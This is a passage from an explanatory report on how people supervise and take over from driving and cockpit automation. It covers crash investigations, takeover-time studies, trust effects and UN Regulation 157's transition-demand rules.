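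*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-examined video of the same 76 drivers to see whether holding the wheel had helped. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%). In the classroom group, drivers with the requirement began to steer a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle and those without it 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups this small cannot rule out a modest benefit, but the requirement clearly did not solve the problem. Holding the wheel might help more when the car itself steers wrongly. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which more drivers corrected a silent drift out of the lane when the system required hands on the wheel from anyone who ignored its attention reminders.

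Trust made a clearer difference. After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. The table leaves out four drivers who gave moderate ratings, none of whom crashed. The times are medians, counted back from when the car reached the obstacle.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible sign of surprise | 7.6 s before | 7.3 s before |
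| Hands to the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups reacted to the obstacle at about the same time, but the trusting drivers began to steer 0.8 seconds later, after the car had travelled another 16 metres. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered at all, and none of them braked. Pipkorn and colleagues warn that the ratings show an association rather than a cause, because drivers gave them after the event and a crash may have affected their answers.

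Attention still mattered. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of the same drives, in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. Trust may therefore delay the response both by making drivers complacent beforehand and by making them hesitate once the obstacle appears. The setting probably also encouraged trust, because the obstacles were harmless, the track had no other traffic, and a safety driver sat in the back seat.

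Pipkorn and colleagues explained the late steering with a theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) had applied to driving. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input, and people act, or change their predictions, when the input doesn't match. As a car nears an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows, an effect called looming. Someone driving by hand brakes or steers when the image grows faster than expected, but someone who expects the car to brake tolerates more looming first. An earlier experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fits this account. When the vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control silently failed to respond, its users braked later than people using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. But the theory does not fully explain why 25 of the 46 trusting drivers avoided the obstacle. They tended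 to show surprise earlier than those who crashed, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Every driver in the test-track experiments used automation, so the results do not show how many would have hit the obstacle when driving manually. A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual driving with Level 2 automation using three hazards that developed on the road. Its result is consistent with that of the Gothenburg experiment, although the study was not a replication. With automation, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and with less time left before a collision. Automation did not reliably delay the driver's first look at a pedestrian approaching from the left. The only difference in first looks at the pedestrian appeared when the hazard never developed, and the paper describes it as a possible false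 positive.

### The seconds available in three road crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) 2019 report, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

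The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to prevent needless emergency braking, and the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator, whom Uber employed to watch the road, had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

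This alarm worked as designed but sounded too late to help the operator. The software had detected something in the road for more than five seconds, but its designers had given it no way to tell her that it could not reliably identify the object. She therefore had no warning of the failure for almost all the time in which she could have acted.

Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes, eight days apart, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night and killed three people. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the cruise control in these cars does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses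 and bridge supports for stopped cars, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, remained on in both cars, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary car at such speeds in the dark.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) towards a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, and the car twice alerted him to look up, the second time eight seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for a total of about one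 second according to one passage of the report, or at most 0.4 seconds according to another. His last look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked or steered.

That glance was probably too short to show that the Honda was standing still. The main cue would have been looming, the growth of a car's image as it gets nearer. For a car of width *w* at distance *d*, approached at speed *v*, the image grows at a rate of roughly *wv*/*d*². At constant speed, it therefore grows 16 times as fast three seconds before impact as it does 12 seconds before, so the cue is weakest when the driver has the most time to use it. Expectation matters too. In laboratory work that the NTSB cites, people could recognise obvious road hazards from clips of less than half a second when half the clips contained one. When only 1% did, they missed the hazard 57% of the time. Still, a woman driving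 ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

The crash in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024 left the driver less time to react. The Ford was doing about 71 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota to help, killing both men. The road curved, so the Ford's driver had a clear view of the Hyundai for about five seconds at most, perhaps less because another car had just swerved out of the way. At 45 mph she would have had nearly eight seconds. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at about twice the legal standard for impairment.

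The car's camera recorded this driver looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but its one photograph showed what looked like a phone in her hand near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated a person in the same position in another Mach-E, and the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The car's sensors detected the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact. The collision warning system requested an alert in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to respond.

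The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' distraction and overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash also to alcohol. It listed as contributing causes the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and, in the Philadelphia crash, Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limiting system. Neither crash shows what an attentive supervisor would have done. Data from the San Antonio car do show that its driver responded quickly to alerts earlier in the trip. BlueCruise had twice switched from hands-free driving to a mode that requires hands on the wheel and displayed an alert, and both times he was applying force to the wheel within two seconds.

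Many drivers probably catch failures of this kind. While investigating BlueCruise in 2025, NHTSA found a pattern of reports in which the cruise control failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle but no crash followed. Owners often said that the lack of braking was unexpected and that they had to brake hard or the car's emergency system stepped in. Nobody knows the ratio of these near misses to crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

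### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Pilots usually have more time than drivers, but their automation is easier to misread. NASA's *Human Factors of Automation In The Airline Cockpit* describes it as a collection of subsystems with different modes that sometimes interact in surprising ways. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and what it is meant to achieve. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a different mode is active or misunderstands what the active one does. The researcher Earl Wiener summed up the experience in three questions pilots ask: what is the automation doing now, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

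On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport at nearly 2,000 feet when its left-hand radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read minus eight feet. The autothrottle relied on that instrument, so it switched to a mode meant for the last moments before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and it kept the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell.

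According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, the crew had joined the descent path late and from above, so they needed to lose height and speed and expected the engines to be idle at that point. The display showed the new mode, but the loss of power looked wrong only when the speed fell below the 144 knots they had selected. The engines remained at idle for about 100 seconds. At about 460 feet, the control column shook to warn that the aircraft was close to stalling. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back. By the time the crew applied full power, the aircraft was too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

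Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 although no instrument had failed. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode that made it start climbing towards an altitude set earlier. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. Together, these actions switched the autothrottle to "hold", a mode in which it leaves the throttles where the pilot put them and no longer controls the speed. The NTSB's 2014 report found that he believed the autothrottle would still maintain the speed.

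The speed fell below the 137-knot target about 35 seconds before impact, and the crew moved the throttles forward with about eight seconds left. The aircraft struck a sea wall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. NASA lists the flight as a case in which the crew lost awareness and did not understand the situation until it was too late.

Both crews had airspeed indicators in front of them throughout, and more time than either Ford driver. In each case the automation was following its own rules, so it gave no warning until the speed was dangerously low. The extra time helped little because the pilots had no reason to doubt that the automation was controlling the speed. Victor and colleagues found the same mistaken expectation on the test track. Pilots have more to misunderstand than drivers, though, because they can also be wrong about how several devices affect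 one another.

According to the NASA slides, understanding automation was not much of a problem in cars "(yet)". BlueCruise comes close to making it one. The dashboard shows whether the system is in hands-free or hands-required mode, but the manual doesn't mention that the cruise control treats stationary vehicles differently above and below 65 mph. A driver who has often felt the car slow down for stopped traffic at 50 mph has good reason to expect the same at 75.

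### Displays, obvious failures and training

One remedy is to show the person what the machine can and cannot handle at that moment. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a symbol that appeared in a driving simulator when the automation was uncertain. When the automation then failed, drivers who had the symbol had a longer time to collision and a better idea of how fallible the system was. Such a symbol could have helped in Tempe, where the software kept changing its classification. It would help less in a failure like the one at Schiphol, because it can show only uncertainty that the system is designed to detect, and the autothrottle treated the false height as correct.

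Displaying what the automation is about to do could help in some of the remaining cases. If a car's screen shows which vehicles it has detected and whether it is about to brake, the driver can notice that a stopped vehicle ahead is missing from the screen before the car fails to brake. But checking the screen takes the driver's eyes off the road, and a crew can overlook a correctly displayed mode when the aircraft is doing what they want, as happened on flight 1951.

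Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and later evidence supports the value of a signal. In test-track research with a similar obstacle, a takeover request issued beforehand reduced crashes to zero. But it is hard to get the machine to issue one. Suppose that one in 1,000 stationary objects detected by a car's radar is a vehicle in its lane, and that the software recognises 99% of those vehicles but mistakes 1% of the harmless objects for one. Only about 9% of its alarms would then be genuine. Designers can avoid the false alarms by requiring more certainty, but then the alarm comes late or not at all, as it did in both Ford crashes.

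Lower speed eases this trade-off because it gives the sensors and the driver more time. The NTSB concluded that if the Philadelphia car had kept to 45 mph, its collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. It recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what these systems can handle. It also asked Ford to require that emergency braking be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers could switch it off. A recent US safety standard covers emergency braking in conditions like those of the two crashes, and better braking would leave fewer failures for drivers to catch.

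Training is the easiest remedy to propose, but the test-track results are discouraging. The classroom course covered the relevant limitation, objects in the lane, only a week before the drive, and drivers still crashed. This does not show that training is useless, because no untrained group faced an obstacle that the car failed to avoid. But many drivers seem to have given more weight to the car's half hour of nearly perfect driving than to the presentation. The NTSB likewise rejected relying on drivers to understand the sensors' limits while judging for themselves how fast to go. NASA noted that even airlines did not teach pilots a conceptual model of how the automation works, and were shortening ground school while the automation grew more complex.

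Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and shares control with the system. Some cars already offer shared steering, which is a step toward the second option. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would probably steer more often, and trust the car less, if it kept to its lane less precisely. They did not test this, and manufacturers might struggle to sell a car deliberately designed to steer less well.

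## Asking a driver to take over and allowing enough time

Level 3 automation should spare drivers from silent failures, because the car issues a takeover request when it reaches a situation it cannot handle. But the driver may be reading or watching a film when the request comes. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments to measure how long people take to take over. Average times range from under a second to about 20 seconds, partly because the experiments put people in very different situations and researchers disagree about what counts as taking over.

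### From the request to steady control

In this example, a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway while its driver uses a tablet, and a crashed vehicle is seven seconds ahead in its lane. The times in the table are rounded averages from simulator experiments with a seven-second warning, and the distances assume that the car holds its speed until the driver acts.

| Time after the request | What happens | Distance left |
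|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A tone sounds and an icon lights up | 233 m |
| About 1 s | The driver looks at the road | 200 m |
| About 2 s | The driver's hands reach the wheel | 167 m |
| About 3 s | The driver first brakes or steers on purpose | 133 m |
| 3 to 7 s | The driver checks the mirrors and changes lane, or stops | 133 m to 0 |
| After that | The driver settles back into a steady speed and lane position | |

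A driver who starts braking after three seconds can still stop by decelerating at about 4.2 m/s², which is firm but well within what tyres can manage on a dry road. After five seconds, stopping would take 8.3 m/s², which is close to the tyres' limit. A slow response therefore leaves the driver with less time and a harder task.

*Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) groups these steps into orientation (looking up, largely by reflex), initiation (deciding what to do and starting to do it) and execution (completing the manoeuvre). Takeover time does not include execution, the stage in which the driver avoids the crash.

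### How simulators measure takeover time

In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a mock-up car facing a projected motorway and does a set task while the simulated automation drives. The experimenter chooses when the request to take over comes. A computer records pedal and steering movements, and often an eye tracker records where the participant looks. Researchers use simulators because they can't ethically send volunteers towards real hazards. But people who feel little danger may be in less of a hurry to respond, as Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*.

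Researchers must also decide which movement counts as taking over. Most often, they count turning the steering wheel two degrees or pressing the brake pedal to 10%, reasoning that smaller movements only steady the car. But Cao and colleagues found ten different rules in the literature. One study used a threshold of a quarter of a degree of steering, and another used ten degrees. In 30 of the 71 papers they reviewed, researchers timed how long participants took to switch off the automation, which in some studies required only pressing a button. Two experiments can therefore report different takeover times for the same behaviour.

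The average takeover times also leave out participants who never responded. In experiments with an obstacle, these participants would have crashed, but they had no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues note that excluding them makes the published averages too short.

### Warnings of five and seven seconds

Many later studies have used the thresholds and the seven-second warning from an experiment at BMW. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 of the company's employees in a moving simulator, with the simulated car travelling at 120 km/h. They told the participants that the system was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them a visual search task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed an accident in the right-hand lane. The request to take over sounded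 at the same moment, five or seven seconds before the car would reach the accident. Drivers could stop or use the free middle lane to go round it. A second group drove the same route by hand and got no warning sound.

Participants given five seconds first acted after 2.1 seconds on average, which left 2.9 seconds for the manoeuvre. Those given seven seconds used some of the extra time to decide, first acting after 2.9 seconds, and still had 4.1 seconds left. Three drivers in the five-second group were overwhelmed and either stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder. This mistake had no consequences in the simulator because no car was in the blind spot.

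Gold and colleagues judged the quality of each takeover by the car's highest acceleration from braking and swerving combined. It averaged 6.8 m/s² with a five-second warning and 5.7 with seven seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people driving by hand, it was 2.9 with five seconds and 1.8 with seven. After their first action, participants with seven seconds' warning had slightly more time left than manual drivers who had seen the accident five seconds ahead, yet they braked and swerved about twice as hard. The two extra seconds evidently didn't make up for lacking the knowledge of the surrounding traffic that the manual drivers already had.

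That comparison includes only five manual drivers, one of whom had moved before the accident came into view, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the direction of the gap is consistent with Bainbridge's point that an operator needs time to understand what the process is doing before controlling it well.

### What makes takeovers slower

The most thorough meta-analysis of such experiments, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown.

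The table shows the effects Zhang and colleagues found when comparing two conditions within the same experiment. This is the fairest test because everything else stayed the same. An asterisk marks effects based on five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| A device held in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
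| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

Looking away from the road adds much less to takeover time than holding something does. One reason is that a driver has to put a phone or tablet down and move both arms back to the wheel. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, this movement takes longer than perceiving the request and working out what it means. They recommend against using handheld devices where a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted or head-up display instead. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 42 papers, similarly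 found that tasks that occupy the eyes and mind lengthen takeover time, and more so when they also occupy the hands.

A phone conversation seems to delay a takeover less than dense traffic does. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers on a quiet road took over after 2.58 seconds with no other task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. In dense traffic the times were 3.52 and 3.66 seconds, so traffic added about 0.9 seconds and conversation less than 0.2.

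A takeover request that uses only a light or icon works poorly, because a driver who is reading may not see it. Once a request includes sound or vibration, refining it further helps little. Signals that showed where the hazard was did not shorten the average takeover time, although they might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the published averages include takeovers by participants who had just practised. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for months is at best in the position of a first-time participant, since participants in an experiment expect something to happen.

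Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It uses the logarithm of takeover time, so each factor multiplies the estimate instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. The baseline estimate is 2.15 seconds, for an urgent request with a sound, made to a Level 3 driver who is looking at a hands-free task and has no other traffic to consider. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26, nearby traffic by 1.20 and a lack of urgency by 1.59. With all three, the estimate rises to about 5.2 seconds. This is still an average, so one driver who took half a minute to take over would barely change it.

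### When drivers set their own pace

Most of these experiments involved an emergency, but many takeovers should be routine, such as when a car is about to leave the motorway. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied routine takeovers with 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper, and took over when asked, with no obstacle ahead and no deadline. According to *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety*, a 2017 article by the University of Southampton, they were travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Drivers took longer when they were reading, and their times varied more.

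The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so these drivers had far more practice than any real driver would get. Yet the slowest response took more than 13 times as long as the fastest. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that the median takeover takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on the task.

Eriksson and Stanton cautioned against using results from emergencies to set the lead time for routine takeovers. According to the University of Southampton, a lead time of about seven seconds could make drivers swerve, brake harshly or change lanes suddenly. Such reactions may be acceptable when they prevent a crash, but in an ordinary handover they needlessly endanger other road users.

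### Ability or motivation

Drivers usually take longer to take over when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues found this both within and across experiments. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) found the same in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, a review of 36 simulator studies.

This result makes it unclear whether takeover time measures ability or motivation. If it measures ability, the average shows roughly how long people need, and a designer should allow at least that much. But the average may mostly show how much of a hurry people were in. The psychologist Heikki Summala had drawn this distinction for braking in ordinary driving, pointing out that people don't always need to react as fast as they can. Zhang and colleagues apply it to takeovers. A driver with plenty of time checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before touching the controls, which makes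 the takeover slower but probably better.

Comparisons of younger and older drivers give some support to this view. Older people process information more slowly, so they should take over later if takeover time measures ability. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even in experiments that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to, which would hide any loss of speed.

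But motivation cannot fully explain takeover times. However urgent the situation, a driver holding a tablet has to free their hands before steering, and one whose eyes were closed needs time to see what is on the road. The effect of the time budget also seems to weaken as the budget grows. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), includes an experiment by Wu and colleagues with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. The average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. In two other experiments in the review, lengthening the budget from about four seconds to about seven hardly changed the average.

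The most likely explanation is that ability sets a minimum takeover time, which depends on the driver's hands, eyes and alertness, and motivation determines how much longer people take. Average takeover times are close to this minimum in emergencies but may be far above it in relaxed handovers. Neither average shows how long a driver needs to take over well, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a short takeover time should not necessarily be a design goal. Short times often indicate danger, because people respond fastest when they have almost no time left.

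### How well people drive after taking over

Researchers have measured the quality of takeovers much less often than their speed. All 36 simulator studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported takeover time, but only eight reported how many drivers crashed. The reviewers also found lower crash rates and shorter takeover times in simpler experiments, which used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task. Such experiments may therefore make takeovers look safer than they are.

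When researchers do measure the quality of a takeover, they use several measures. One is the smallest time to collision, meaning how close in time the car came to hitting something at its current speed. Others are the hardest braking, the sharpest steering and the standard deviation of lane position, which shows how much the car weaves. These measures can conflict. A driver who slams on the brakes scores well on time to collision by staying clear of the obstacle, but may get hit from behind. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that no single measure is enough, and that researchers should combine measures of the car's movement with drivers' reports of effort and comfort.

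Control can also stay unsteady long after the driver's first action. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 drivers in the University of Leeds simulator, on a motorway at up to 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes for a minute of manual driving. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more.

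In both drives, the drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then made a burst of exaggerated ones and took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.25 km in 40 seconds. Drivers whose automation had switched off because they were looking away also kept shifting their gaze for up to 40 seconds, whereas those on the fixed schedule watched the road more consistently.

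Merat and colleagues concluded that people regain control better when they expect the change. However, the two drives differed in more than predictability, because in one of them the automation handed over control only when drivers were already inattentive. The ten-second delay may have occurred because drivers had little to correct, since a car that the automation has just centred in its lane takes a while to drift. Every driver had also taken part in two earlier studies of the same system, so newcomers might take longer to settle.

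*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* gives a shorter figure, with the variation in steering no longer changing significantly after about eight seconds. That is still longer than the average warning of six seconds in the literature it reviewed. The drivers' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still falling in the last time windows measured, which began after 12 seconds. The measured length of a takeover therefore depends heavily on whether one looks at steering, lane position or the driver's arousal. All of these figures are much longer than the two or three seconds that drivers typically need for their first action.

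### Drowsy drivers and real roads

The SAE standard requires Level 3 drivers to remain receptive to a takeover request, which rules out sleeping. The experiments provide little evidence of how often drivers would fail to remain receptive. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their models because too few studies recorded it, and the 1.19-second delay for closed eyes comes from a handful of studies. A participant told to close their eyes is probably easier to rouse than a driver who has fallen asleep.

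Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can also come from long and boring monitoring. A fatigued driver may be wide awake but still struggle to understand what is happening. Automation can cause this fatigue, especially on the long, monotonous trips when people most want to use it.

Evidence from real roads is scarce too. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. The largest set of road data that Liang and colleagues describe contains 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds and an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. But these takeovers were by test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are probably a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading a newspaper would take over.

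Eriksson, Banks and Stanton made a closer comparison by asking 12 drivers to take over from a Tesla's Autopilot on a public motorway. These drivers were generally faster than the 26 in the simulator, although the different kinds of handover ranked similarly in both settings. Simulators may therefore be better for finding out what slows people down than for predicting how many seconds they will take. But Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so this comparison doesn't show how people behave when they are allowed to stop watching the road.

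### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h in January 2023. The regulation's term for the takeover request is "transition demand".

The automation must keep driving after the takeover demand begins. Within four seconds, the demand must grow stronger and add a signal the driver can feel. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre to stop by itself, but normally not until at least ten seconds after the demand began. People sometimes mistake this minimum wait for the time a driver has to avoid a hazard.

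The ten seconds do not always apply. After a severe failure of the automation or the vehicle, the car may start the minimum-risk manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, the automation must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. For an event it can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the automation must issue the demand early enough for the car to wait for a response and, if none comes, stop before that point.

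In the minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, usually in its own lane, at no more than about 4 m/s² in normal circumstances. From 130 km/h, stopping at that rate takes about nine seconds and 163 metres. If the car first waits ten seconds at full speed, it travels another 361 metres, or about 524 metres in total. A map can show the end of a motorway from that far away, but a car's sensors often can't detect a stopped lorry at that distance, for example beyond a bend. The automation therefore has to deal with sudden obstacles itself, because the driver may not have enough time to take over.

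The regulation also partly addresses drowsiness. The car must check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't confirmed this within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. A driver could therefore sleep for up to 45 seconds before the demand begins, but not for an entire journey. When a driver responds to a demand by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off the automation.

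However, the rule does not guarantee steady control. Drivers who take over at the ninth second may still be in the unsteady period that Merat and colleagues observed. Under it, some of the unhurried drivers in the Southampton simulator would have found the car already slowing down when they took over, although a demand that grew stronger would probably have made them respond sooner.

### Why the slow tail matters more than the average

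An example with assumed values shows how much the spread of takeover times matters. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms are normally distributed. This distribution has a long tail on the slow side, as real takeover times do. If the mean takeover time is *m* and the standard deviation is *s*, the logarithms have variance *σ*² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and mean *μ* = ln *m* − *σ*²/2. The share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is 1 − Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

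The table applies this formula to three imaginary groups of drivers. It includes a column for six seconds because drivers need time to complete the manoeuvre after their first action. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers needed at least four seconds after that action to keep collisions down to the rate the researchers had set. If drivers have ten seconds in total, this leaves six for the first action.

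| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Slower than 6 s | Slower than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 s | 1.5 s | 2.7 s | 4% | 0.3% |
| B | 3 s | 3 s | 2.1 s | 11% | 3% |
| C | 6 s | 4 s | 5.0 s | 38% | 13% |

Groups A and B have the same mean, and the median driver in B is faster, yet more than ten times as many drivers in B miss the ten-second limit. Comparing means or medians alone would therefore not reveal that B has more late drivers. In group C, the mean is twice as long as in A, but the share of late drivers is nearly 50 times as large. If a fleet issued a million requests a year, drivers would miss the limit about 2,700 times in group A and about 126,000 times in group C.

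Group C's combination of a longer mean and a wider spread is realistic, because the two usually go together. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between mean takeover time and its standard deviation. Anything that slows drivers on average, such as holding a phone, therefore probably has a larger effect on the number who take over very late.

More drivers may respond very late than this formula suggests, because it describes people who are all doing roughly the same thing at different speeds and doesn't account for someone who has fallen asleep. If one driver in 200 in group A were asleep and didn't respond within ten seconds, the share missing the limit would rise from 0.27% to 0.77%, while the average among those who responded would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues say that they cannot determine a safe time budget from their meta-analysis, partly because crashes may come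 from extremely rare cases of this kind. They ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover instead of only averages.

If the car can reliably perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, a driver who responds late won't necessarily crash. How often cars stop in a motorway lane then depends on how many drivers respond too slowly. Stopping there is much better than driving on with no one in control, but it still creates a hazard for the traffic behind.

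### Setting the time budget

The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, partly because their goals differ. Wan and Wu, who wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, considered ten seconds acceptable after testing budgets of up to a minute. Yin and Pan found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Speed also matters, since seven seconds may suit a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h but be longer than necessary at 80 km/h.

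Liang and colleagues propose that the car adapt the time budget to the driver and the situation. It would predict the takeover time from sensor data on the road and the driver, then add a buffer for the manoeuvre. They hypothesise that outcomes improve as the budget grows, peak and then slowly worsen, because a driver who receives a request long before anything happens may take it for a false alarm. They leave this curve for others to measure. From the recommended budgets, they calculate an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, which suggests that most of the budget should be for the time after the driver's first action.

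That figure is uncertain because in eight of the 11 studies they list, the recommended time budget was the longest one the researchers had tested, or longer. If those researchers had tested longer budgets, they might have recommended them, and the calculated buffer would have been larger.

The proposal is also partly circular, because the takeover time that the car must predict depends partly on the budget it offers. In the BMW experiment, two more seconds of warning lengthened takeover time by 0.8 seconds, so drivers kept only about 60% of the extra time for the manoeuvre. If that pattern continued, a six-second buffer would require a budget of about ten seconds, rather than the eight a designer would get by adding six seconds to the 2.1 that drivers took in the shorter condition. This estimate is extrapolated from only two points, and the experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that the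 effect levels off with longer budgets, but a system designed without allowing for it would regularly leave drivers with less time than intended.

A more basic limit is how early the car can detect a problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest improving this with better sensors and communication between vehicles. Slowing down as soon as the request begins would also help. A car that brakes gently from 130 km/h at 2 m/s² is down to 58 km/h after ten seconds and has covered 261 metres instead of 361, so a driver who is slow to respond has an easier task and more road left.

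## When an autopilot hands control back to the pilots

A car can stop in its lane if its driver ignores a takeover request, but an airliner has to keep moving quickly through the air for its wings to hold it up. If it slows down too much, or its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, the smooth flow over them breaks down and they lose much of their lift, which pilots call a stall. After a handback in flight, somebody therefore has to fly the aircraft steadily until it can land, which may take hours over an ocean.

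The nearest thing to a minimum-risk manoeuvre in flying is to hold a known combination of pitch (how far the nose points above the horizon) and engine thrust. At a given weight and height, the right combination brings the aircraft to roughly the right speed, even if the crew can't read it. Airlines therefore give pilots tables of these settings.

### Why autopilots disconnect when sensors disagree

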